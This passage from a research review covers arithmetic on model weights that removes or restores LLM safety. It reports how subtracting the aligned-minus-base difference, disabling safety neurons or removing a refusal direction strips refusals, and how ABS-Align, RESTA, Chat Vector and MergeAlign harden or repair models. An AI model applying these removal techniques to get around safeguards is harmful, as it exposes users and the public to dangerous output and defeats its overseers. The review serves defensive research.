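If the base weights are public, no change to the aligned model can protect it from complete subtraction. Suppose that a developer hardens the model in some way and releases the result, $\theta_A'$. Then

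$$\theta_A'-(\theta_A'-\theta_B)=\theta_B$$

whatever the hardening did. At most, the developer can influence what happens part of the way there, for example by making the model lose its skills as quickly as its refusals.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) presents ABS-Align, which defends against more targeted edits. In many aligned models, refusals depend heavily on a small number of neurons, so an attacker can remove most of the safety by disabling them. ABS-Align gradually switches these neurons off while continuing to train the model on safe answers, which forces it to learn to refuse using other neurons. After training, the method switches the original neurons back on, so the model can rely on both sets.

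The experiments covered four models. The first two result columns give a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the attacked model helps with harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that the model fulfils, averaged over ten kinds of disguise. Each cell shows the results before and after hardening.

| Model | Disabling safety neurons | Removing a refusal direction | Disguised requests |
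|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

A control experiment on the Gemma model indicates that spreading safety across neurons matters. The same extra training without switching off any neurons lowered the score in the first column only to 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the full method. The hardened models also remained fairly resistant when the attack disabled up to three times as many neurons, scoring between 0.25 and 0.39. Mistaken refusals of harmless questions stayed at 4% or below, and most skill scores changed by only a few points.

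Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test subtracting a weight difference, and they explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. There is little reason to expect their protection to extend to subtraction. Disabling neurons works because safety behaviour depends on a small number of them, and ABS-Align spreads it across more. Subtraction acts on every weight that alignment changed, so it affects safety behaviour wherever training has put it. ABS-Align might still change how quickly refusals decline as more of the difference is subtracted, but that would need a separate measurement.

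Withholding the base weights would stop outsiders from computing the aligned-minus-base difference, but only for future models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also would not prevent easier attacks that need no base model. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on ten harmful examples, its refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 10%. Withholding the weights would also stop people from using the difference to repair a fine-tuned model.

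## How well does adding a safety vector repair a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning an aligned model to give it a new skill often weakens its refusals, even when every training example is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 everyday questions and answers and checked that none touched on safety. They translated the set into eight other languages, then used LoRA to fine-tune six aligned models on each language separately. The models came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Each model then responded to 440 harmful prompts, and a judge model counted the responses that complied. The table gives harmful-response rates in English for the smallest model in each family.

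| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Qwen3 model seems to have become safer, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the training probably damaged it in general. A gentler training setting reduced the Gemma model's rate after English data from 65.5% to 44.1%. The models with 3 and 4 billion weights mostly changed less. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed after English data, but after Portuguese data it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Scores on a short general-knowledge test did not consistently rise or fall with safety, so a stable score doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is still safe.

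Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, found the same problem in slightly larger models. They used LoRA to fine-tune four aligned models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on harmless data in up to five subjects, which gave 16 fine-tuned models. The average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful questions fell in 15 of the 16 and stayed the same in the other. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, and fine-tuning on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Fine-tuning on code barely changed the rate for Qwen3 4B but lowered it from 78% to 14% for Llama 3.2 3B.

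How safe a model appears can depend on which harmful requests it is tested on. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Adding a safety vector may therefore appear to repair a model fully on one test set but only partly on another.

### How RESTA repairs a model

RESTA (Bhardwaj et al., 2024) set out the repair method that later work builds on. It treats the change made by fine-tuning, $\delta$, as a useful change minus some amount of the safety vector $v$, and adds half of $v$ back to the model.

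This account assumes that harmless fine-tuning damages safety along the same direction as the deliberately harmful fine-tuning that produced the vector. If some of the damage lies in other directions, no coefficient will reverse it exactly, although adding the vector might still make the model behave safely.

RESTA also has an optional step called DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which Bhardwaj and colleagues took from earlier work by Yu and colleagues. DARE sets a random share $p$ of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. With both steps, the repaired model is

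$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_A+\frac{(1-m)\odot\delta}{1-p}+\lambda\,v$$

where $\theta_A$ is the aligned model, $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones with a share $p$ of ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Bhardwaj and colleagues set $p$ to 0.3. A change of 0.07 in some weight then becomes 0 with a probability of 30% and 0.1 otherwise, so its average stays at 0.07.

Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can perform about as well after more than 90% of their changes are dropped at random. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that DARE helps the repair because fewer changes remain to oppose the safety vector, but they concede that enlarging the surviving changes could cancel this benefit.

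### Results on Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues made ten models to repair by fine-tuning the aligned Llama 2 7B on each of five data sets (Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics), once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions in English. The largest, CATQA, was created for the study and has 550 questions in 11 categories, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. The other questions came from three existing collections, with 196 from HarmfulQA and 200 each from AdversarialQA and DangerousQA. The results exclude answers that GPT-4 declined to judge. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over the five data sets, before and after adding the vector without DARE.

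| Test | Original Llama 2 | LoRA models | Fully fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2% | 33.6% → 13.2% | 22.2% → 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% → 5.9% | 10.6% → 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% → 10.3% | 16.5% → 3.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% → 2.5% | 5.7% → 0.8% |

The vector lowered the rate on all four tests for both kinds of fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models came close to the original, while the LoRA models remained clearly less safe on three of the tests. On DangerousQA, the fully fine-tuned models were slightly safer than the original, but the difference was only one or two questions in 200.

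Four of the averages in the table differ from those Bhardwaj and colleagues published for the fully fine-tuned models, which were 12.0% and 2.6% on AdversarialQA and 4.8% and 0.7% on DangerousQA. Their results for the individual models show that the published averages count the Hindi model twice and omit the code model. The error is in both the preprint and the ACL conference version, and it affects the abstract, which reports a fall from 9.2% to 1.5% across the three existing collections. The 1.5% also appears to combine the better result on each test, with or without DARE. Without DARE, the correct average falls from 10.9% to 2.0%. The fine-tuned models were thus somewhat less safe than the abstract suggests, but the repair still removed about four fifths of the harmful responses.

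Nearly all of the repair came from the safety vector, and DARE made little difference. Across the four tests, DARE lowered the average rate after repair from 8.0% to 6.9% for the LoRA models and raised it from 2.6% to 2.8% for the fully fine-tuned ones. DARE alone lowered the LoRA models' rate on CATQA only from 33.6% to 31.5%, and all of that fall came from the Hindi model, whose rate dropped from 21.2% to 9.0%.

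### Did the vector have an advantage on CATQA?

To make the safety vector, Bhardwaj and colleagues picked 100 CATQA questions that a fine-tuned English model had answered harmfully and used them to train the unaligned copy. These were almost a fifth of the questions in the CATQA test, and the paper gives no CATQA score that excludes them.

The other three tests are a fairer check, especially HarmfulQA, whose topics Bhardwaj and colleagues describe as separate from CATQA's categories. For the LoRA models, the vector removed 61% of the harmful responses on CATQA and between 65% and 69% on the other tests. If the overlap had inflated the results, the CATQA figure should have been higher than the others. The overlap may still have helped on the 100 questions themselves, but the vector also works on questions that were not used to make it.

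### Why did the LoRA models keep a larger gap?

Bhardwaj and colleagues do not explain why the repair left the LoRA models less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. Part of the reason is that LoRA had done more damage to begin with, and every model got the same coefficient of 0.5. By their account of RESTA, adding half of the safety vector is too little when fine-tuning removed more than half of it.

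Models with about the same initial damage show how much this matters:

| Test | LoRA model | Fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| CATQA | English: 33.2% → 13.5% | English: 34.0% → 9.4% |
| AdversarialQA | English: 31.3% → 10.2% | Chinese: 31.3% → 7.8% |

In these pairs, the repaired LoRA model is only two to four points worse, compared with an average difference of 8.5 points on CATQA. Greater initial damage therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the gap.

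The rest may come from the vectors, since each kind of model had its own. If the two vectors differ in magnitude, a coefficient of 0.5 makes a larger correction to one group than to the other. LoRA also restricts how each block of weights can change, so its vector may miss some directions that matter for safety. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations.

A larger coefficient might have closed much of the gap, as a value of about 1 did for the Chinese model. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they lacked the budget to try many settings on every model, so a tuned coefficient may work better than the results at 0.5 suggest.

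### Harmful questions in other languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Vietnamese and Chinese, and speakers of each language corrected the translations. The table gives average harmful-response rates for the models fine-tuned on Chinese and English data.

| Language of the questions | Original Llama 2 | LoRA models | Fully fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% → 27.4% | 45.5% → 24.1% |
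| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% → 37.8% | 51.9% → 27.4% |

The vector, made from English questions, clearly reduces harmful answers in both languages too, but it leaves far more of them than in English. The repaired models still answered roughly a quarter to more than a third of the questions harmfully. Some of this was to be expected, because the original Llama 2 was also less safe in these languages, and a repair can only aim to restore the original's safety. But the repaired models gave harmful answers much more often than the original did.

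The figures reported for the repaired LoRA models in Vietnamese are identical to those for the repaired, fully fine-tuned models in Chinese, at 25.27% for the Chinese model, 29.51% for the English model and 27.39% on average. All three are unlikely to match to two decimal places by coincidence, so one set is probably a copying error.

### What the repair costs in skill

Adding the safety vector could also undo some of what the model learned from fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave each model one test of the skill its fine-tuning was meant to improve. They report that, averaged over the five tests, RESTA lowered performance by 2.41% for the LoRA models and by 0.47% for the fully fine-tuned ones. These losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 49% would count as 2%.

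| Test | LoRA: original → fine-tuned → repaired | Full: original → fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 → 65.0 → 64.2 | 61.4 → 65.8 → 65.8 |
| Hindi | 35.6 → 41.5 → 40.6 | 35.6 → 43.2 → 43.0 |
| English | 87.0 → 90.0 → 89.0 | 87.0 → 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Code | 11.6 → 15.9 → 14.6 | 11.6 → 18.3 → 17.7 |
| Mathematics | 22.7 → 26.4 → 26.4 | 22.7 → 31.4 → 31.8 |

Most of the average loss comes from code, where scores were so low that a small drop is large in relative terms. The code test, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the LoRA model's fall from 15.9% to 14.6% means it solved 24 problems instead of 26.

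Fine-tuning is meant to improve skill, so the loss is more informative when compared with that gain. Across the five tests, LoRA fine-tuning added a total of about 20 points, and the repair removed about 4 of them, or roughly a fifth. Full fine-tuning added 30 points, and the repair removed less than half a point. The loss for the LoRA models is therefore less trivial than 2.41% sounds, although differences of one or two problems could be due to chance.

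These tests do not show whether the repaired models refuse too much, because Bhardwaj and colleagues gave them no harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. A model that had started refusing such requests could still score just as well on mathematics or Chinese.

### Tests by other researchers

RESTA has a more mixed record outside the original paper. *EnchTable*, which introduces a rival method, tests RESTA on three publicly available models that others built on Llama 3 8B. Some of these models may derive from the base model rather than the aligned one.

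| Model | Harmful-response rate | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% → 2.0% | 67.4 → 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 47.1% → 4.2% | 59.7 → 44.3 |
| Medicine | 10.9% → 23.5% | |

The repair brought the code and mathematics models to about the 3.0% rate of the aligned Llama 3 8B. But the models lost much more skill than the Llama 2 models did, and the mathematics model's score on grade-school problems dropped from 77.8% to 55.0%. Zhou and colleagues designed their filtered version of the safety vector to reduce such losses.

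Adding the vector made the medical model less safe. It improved on one of four sets of questions and got worse on the other three. The table shows averages of its scores on the four sets; the published averages are slightly different, at 8.3% and 23.3%, but also show a loss of safety. RESTA's account of the damage doesn't predict this. The medical model had lost little safety, so half of the vector may have been too much, but by that account an excess should cause extra refusals, not extra harmful answers. *EnchTable*'s explanation is that safety is entangled with the way a model reasons about its task, so a single vector does not suit every subject.

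Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, then applied a repair based on a safety vector. Their case study suggests that a repair can restore general refusals but miss a problem specific to the model's task.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests in general | 91.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Refusals of requests to lend unfairly | 8.3% | 0% | 4.2% |
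| Answers that cite traits such as sex or religion | 66.7% | 95.8% | 91.7% |

The repaired model looks safer than the original when judged only by general refusals, but it still justified almost all of its lending decisions with traits that fair-lending rules protect. The original model also did poorly on lending, so there was little safety to restore there. The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. The change from 0% to 4.2% therefore probably reflects a single answer.

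### Is retraining better?

The usual alternative to adding a vector is to give the damaged model more safety training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 950 example questions in 19 categories of harm. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the safer one more likely relative to the other, generally restored the most safety. The other methods partly or wholly train models to imitate example answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this teaches models the wording of safe answers more than the preference for safety.

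Retraining can also make a model worse. DPO noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general skills, but not Gemma 2's. Retraining with LoRA on another collection of 500 examples lowered one Llama 3.1 model's average skill score from 77.5 to 55.8, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poorer instruction-following. Most methods restored little safety with that collection, so the choice of data matters as well as the method. When a Gemma 2 model had kept most of its safety, several kinds of retraining made it slightly less safe.

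These results can't be compared directly with RESTA's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their models unsafe, whereas RESTA's models lost safety as a side effect of learning Chinese or mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also used newer models and different test questions and judges.

Seth and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing a vector and two training methods on the same fine-tuning tasks with the same tests. They made the vector by giving an aligned model extra safety training with DPO, then subtracting the model's original weights from the new ones. The first training method, SafeGrad, repeats the original fine-tuning but removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety. The second, NPO (negative preference optimization), trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely. The table gives average refusal rates over the seven sets of harmful questions.

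| Fine-tuned model | Aligned model | After fine-tuning | Vector added | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Adding the vector gave the highest refusal rate where fine-tuning had done little damage and the lowest where it had done more. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the rate by 19 to 21 points in all three subjects, although the damage ranged from 3 to 29 points. The vector therefore behaved more like a fixed increase in refusals than a repair matched to the damage. With the vector added, the model fine-tuned on mathematics refused much more often than the aligned model, while those fine-tuned on law and code refused less often. For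 the three models with substantial damage, the vector restored 68% to 84% of the lost refusals.

Seth and colleagues warn that their average does not distinguish proper refusals from indiscriminate ones, so NPO's 99.1% could come from a model that refuses too readily. SafeGrad's skill scores are somewhat reassuring, since its models scored 8.9 points higher in mathematics and 10.1 points higher in law than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

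The methods also have different requirements. SafeGrad requires the original fine-tuning data and hours of training, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it. NPO works on a finished model but requires examples of harmful answers to train against. Adding an existing safety vector takes seconds, so a user can try it before deciding whether the remaining damage justifies retraining.

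## Can the aligned-minus-base difference give safety to a model that never had it?

Many specialised models have never had safety training. Their developers train a base model further on text in another language or field, but lack the data or money to align it. If the original developer has published an aligned version of that base model, adding the aligned-minus-base difference to the specialised model might supply the missing safety without further training.

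### The Chat Vector experiment

*Chat Vector* is the clearest test of this idea. Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues took the base Llama 2 13B and pre-trained it further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then added the difference between Meta's aligned Llama 2 and the original base model. With $\theta_C$ for the model after its further pre-training,

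$$\theta_C+(\theta_A-\theta_B)=\theta_A+(\theta_C-\theta_B)$$

The right-hand side is the aligned model plus the task vector for learning Chinese. Adding the alignment vector to a Chinese model therefore produces exactly the same weights as adding the Chinese vector to an aligned model, as long as both coefficients are 1.

The more obvious way to teach an aligned model Chinese is to train it on Chinese text, but this can erode its alignment. Huang and colleagues tried this too, along with the standard alternative of fine-tuning the Chinese base model on instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers from GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation examples. They also made a version with both the fine-tuning and the vector.

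They measured toxicity and harmful responses. For toxicity, they had GPT-4 translate about 2,200 unfinished passages into Chinese. Over half of the passages came from a set known to provoke toxic text. Each model continued the passages, and Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the continuations. The table gives the share it rated toxic.

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
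| Chinese base model | 8% | 15% |
| Chinese base model plus vector | 1% | 2% |
| Chinese base model, fine-tuned | 4% | |
| Aligned model, pre-trained further on Chinese | 4% | 3% |
| Aligned model, pre-trained further and fine-tuned | 3% | |

The paper labels these results (0.08, 0.01 and so on) as percentages, but they must be fractions, because 0.01% of 2,200 texts is less than one text. Read as fractions, they show that the vector removed most of the toxic output and did better than ordinary fine-tuning. However, continuing a rude passage politely is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

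SafetyPrompts, a Chinese collection, is a better test of refusals. The team drew 200 questions from it in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

| Category | Fine-tuned | Vector added | Fine-tuned, then vector added | Aligned model trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
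| Crime | 37.5% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Ethics | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Average | 21.4% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 7.9% |

The vector helped most with insults, discrimination and crime, where the fine-tuned model did badly. On physical harm, the model with only the vector gave 11 harmful answers in 200, while the fine-tuned model gave 3. The paper does not report SafetyPrompts results for the Chinese base model before either treatment, so it is unknown how much the vector alone changed the results on this test.

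Role play also got around the safety more easily than these averages suggest. On 1,000 role-play prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the harmful-response rate was 46.6% for the fine-tuned model, 32.1% for the fine-tuned model with the vector and 23.0% for the model with only the vector.

Adding the vector also improved instruction-following. GPT-4 gave answers to 80 translated questions a score out of 10, treating its own answers as perfect. The Chinese base model scored 7.03 with the vector, 6.13 with fine-tuning and 7.37 with both. The aligned model trained on Chinese scored 6.46. In a separate run with 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on Chinese left a model almost unable to answer in English, with a score of 1.64, while the model with the vector scored 7.04. A knowledge test showed no harm from the vector, but it could hardly have detected any, because all the scores were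 between 25% and 28%, close to chance on four-option questions.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

The main side effect was that models with the vector often answered Chinese questions in English. This was worst in Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another team's model, which Huang and colleagues used to check their results. The table shows the effect of adding half or all of the vector to this model and to its fine-tuned version. Harmful-response rates are averaged over the seven SafetyPrompts categories.

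| Model | Instruction score | Harmful-response rate | SafetyPrompts answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA plus half the vector | 4.61 | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA plus the full vector | 7.07 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuned version | 7.58 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned version plus half the vector | 7.89 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned version plus the full vector | 7.86 | 0.6% | 48.1% |

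With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA was very safe but responded in Chinese to only a fifth of the safety questions. With half the vector, it responded in Chinese but gave harmful answers far more often and followed instructions poorly. Some of the apparent safety may have come from switching to English, the language in which Llama 2's alignment was strongest. An English refusal avoids giving a Chinese speaker a harmful answer, but it still serves them poorly.

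The best evidence that the vector can make a model safe in Chinese comes from the team's own fine-tuned model. After they added the full vector, the model answered every SafetyPrompts question in Chinese, and its harmful-response rate fell from 21.4% to 3.4%. However, the model had been trained on GPT-4's answers, some of which may have been refusals, so it may already have learned some safety before the vector was added.

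Chinese-LLaMA scored 7.07 with the full vector and 4.61 with half of it, but the paper gives no score for the model without the vector, so we can't tell whether the loss was disproportionate. If that score was about 2.2, the effect was proportional. In the fine-tuned version, the effect clearly wasn't proportional, because half the vector produced as much improvement as all of it. This may be because a model that can already follow instructions needs only a little more from the vector, whereas a base model has to get the whole ability from it.

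Later results on the scaling coefficient are mixed. Cao and colleagues added between 0.5 and 1.5 times the Llama 3 difference to base Llama 3.1 models and found that most skill scores changed little, peaking at a coefficient near 1. Their models also had no fine-tuning, so the explanation that fits Chinese-LLaMA does not apply to them. Pre-training data for newer base models may contain more instruction-like text, which would leave less for the difference to add.

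### Mistral, Korean and other versions

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models but tested only instruction-following. For Korean, they added the Llama 2 vector to a 7-billion-parameter model that another developer had pre-trained further on Korean text. The resulting model scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned version, and answered every question in Korean.

They also used Breeze 7B, a version of Mistral's 7B model with further pre-training in Traditional Chinese. Adding half of Mistral's aligned-minus-base difference to Breeze gave a score of 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the aligned version that Breeze's developer released. Breeze has a larger vocabulary than Mistral's model, so the layers that convert words to numbers and back have different sizes in the two models, and the team left those layers out of the addition.

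Differences from two other aligned versions of Llama 2, Xwin and Tulu 2, worked about as well as Meta's on the Chinese base model, with scores of 7.28 and 6.85. None of these experiments shows whether safety transferred.

### Models trained on medicine and finance

The strongest safety results come from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one specialised in medicine and the other in finance, that had received no explicit safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) presents MergeAlign, which adds Meta's aligned-minus-base difference to a model trained in a specific field from the same base model. The researchers tested the method on both models with 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers, and 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, using a different judge model for each set.

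| Model | Harmful responses, red-team prompts | Harmful responses, BeaverTails | Average skill in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 70% → 2% | 32% → 0.3% | 61.4 → 61.3 |
| Finance | 47% → 2% | 20% → 0.3% | 74.5 → 74.1 |

Both models ended up about as safe as Meta's aligned Llama 3 8B. The red-team prompts are the harder test, because the base Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 77% of them but only 29% of the BeaverTails prompts.

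The averages understate the loss of skill on some tasks. The finance model lost 6.8 points on questions about financial reports and 5.4 points on finding names in text, but gained 8.8 points on judging the sentiment of financial news. The paper also doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unclear how much of the new safety is excessive refusal.

Training the two specialised models to prefer safe answers, using direct preference optimization, worked far less well. It lowered the medicine model's rate on the red-team prompts only from 70% to 60% and raised the finance model's from 47% to 65%. However, the researchers used LoRA and 7,000 examples, and Meta had spent much more on alignment. The comparison therefore shows how much a small developer gains by reusing Meta's work, not that addition is a better method than training.

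In two further cases, both with Qwen2.5 7B, MergeAlign made a code model safer with little loss of coding ability, but made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. That could explain the lost skill, but not the lost safety. Both losses would make sense if the mathematics training had moved the model too far from the base for addition to work.

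### Languages with little text

*BYOL* (2026) applies a similar method to Māori and to Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. The team pre-trained Google's base Gemma 3 further on each language, fine-tuned it on instructions, and then combined it with Google's aligned version. For Chichewa, they added 40% of the aligned-minus-base difference and 60% of the changes from the language training to the base model, which is equivalent to a weighted average of the aligned and language-trained models.

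The language training had left the 4-billion-weight Chichewa model much worse than the aligned Gemma 3 on three English tests of bias and toxicity. Merging recovered most of the difference:

| Test | Aligned Gemma 3 4B | Chichewa model | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ, higher is better) | 59.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |

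The 12-billion-weight merged models matched or slightly beat the aligned Gemma 3 on the first two tests and stayed somewhat more toxic on the third. But the team ran no safety tests in Chichewa or Māori, the languages they built the models for, and none of the three tests measures refusals. They say that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

The aligned-minus-base difference can carry only the safety that the aligned model had, and that safety can be weaker outside English. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that the aligned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both gave substantially more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. RESTA's tests also suggest weaker safety in Chinese and Vietnamese. In those tests, further fine-tuning on a single language made the models even less safe, and adding the weight changes from a safety-trained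 model generally reversed some of the damage. Because those models were already aligned, the tests show that safety can be partly restored but provide little evidence about models that never had it.

### New versions of a base model

Developers could also use the difference to avoid repeating alignment whenever they update a base model. Cao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested this on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but measured only skills, not safety. At 70 billion weights, the resulting model had about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own aligned Llama 3.1. Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding the newer difference to the older 8B base model. This raised its instruction-following score from 34.5 to 76.6, the same score as Meta's aligned Llama 3.0. On hard mathematics problems it scored 44.7, compared with 28.8 for Meta's model.

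Lin and colleagues also transferred language training between aligned models. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3.0 8B on Turkish, then added the resulting change to the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2. The same procedure raised the score by 4.7 points in Malagasy and lowered it by 0.7 in Sinhala. Fine-tuning on a language can weaken a model's refusals, and a vector from such fine-tuning would also weaken refusals in the model it is added to, but Lin and colleagues did not check for this effect.

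Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, used the method on much newer models. They further pre-trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of text related to Cantonese and Hong Kong, then added the difference between Qwen's aligned and base versions to each. The 8-billion-weight model scored about 2 points higher than Qwen's own aligned model on a set of knowledge tests. The larger model, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, scored 1.9 points lower than its aligned counterpart. Around 4% of the larger model's answers to English questions did not end properly.

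The two models differ in size, design and the kind of aligned model that supplied the difference, so the cause of the larger model's loss is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues say the addition provides alignment, among other things, but they evaluated the merged models on knowledge and language, not on harmful requests.

The merged models also kept the aligned models' language habits. The merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese before answering a Cantonese question, as Qwen's model did, even though the further pre-training had used mostly Traditional Chinese. This resembles the English answers in *Chat Vector*. In both cases, adding the difference also transferred the language the original developer had used for alignment.

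### When does the transfer work?

Cao and colleagues require the two models to have the same architecture and the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. People who adapt a model to a new language often enlarge its vocabulary, which breaks the tokenizer condition. The Breeze experiment shows that a model can still follow instructions well when the affected layers are left out, but nobody has shown that leaving them out preserves safety.

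The models must also descend from the same or closely related base models. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* tries to loosen this condition by keeping only the parts of a task vector that agree with the receiving model's gradients. This requires some computation on example data, so it is not pure arithmetic. When the two models differ in depth, Rinaldi and colleagues suggest removing layers from the deeper one or repeating the last block of the shallower one. They also caution that easier transfer between versions must not compromise the models' integrity.

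Finally, the receiving model must not have drifted too far from the base model used in the subtraction. In Lin and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiments, the kind of training mattered more than the number of steps. A mathematics vector from a checkpoint at 300,000 steps improved the score of the checkpoint at 600,000 steps from 19.4% to 26.6%. But a vector from a checkpoint only 6,000 steps into the next stage of pre-training, which used different data, slightly harmed the checkpoint from the end of the first stage. The reverse transfer helped, so the effect of drift depends on the direction of the transfer.

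Further pre-training is a particular risk. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) found that it changes the weights much more than post-training does, possibly so much that addition no longer works well. Where the papers give a figure, the successful language transfers used fairly little further pre-training, from 433 million tokens for Chichewa to 3.1 billion for Traditional Chinese. A model trained on hundreds of billions of new tokens might respond quite differently.

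Even a small amount of further pre-training can weaken a model's other skills. Cao and colleagues pre-trained the base Llama 3.1 8B further on material about a new subject, then added the difference between Meta's aligned and base models. The resulting model answered 77% of 60 questions on the subject, while Meta's aligned model answered none. But it scored 9 points lower than Meta's aligned model on coding and 11 points lower on tool use. The 70-billion-weight version lost only 1 and 4 points on the same tests.

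The acceptable amount of drift probably depends on the model family, because alignment changes some families far more than others. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports an average change, relative to the size of the original weights, of 0.6% for Mistral 7B v0.3, 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% to 16% for the Llama 3.2 models. A coefficient of 1 is therefore a much larger edit in some families than in others, so a value that works for Llama 2 can't be assumed to work for Mistral or Qwen.

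## Can a safety vector be filtered so that it costs less skill?

Adding a safety vector can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on a newly learned task and still leave the model unsafe. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3.1 8B to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, then repaired the result with RESTA. Accuracy fell from 63% to 25%, and the repaired model refused only 33% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same steps lowered accuracy only from 68% to 63% and raised the refusal rate from 20% to 94%.

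Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to a part of the safety vector that suppresses general skills. Some researchers therefore filter the vector to try to keep only the part that restores refusals, while others edit the fine-tuning changes instead.

### How LSSF filters the vector

For each weight matrix, LSSF finds the directions in which the matrix's output varies most while the aligned model refuses harmful requests, and keeps only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions.

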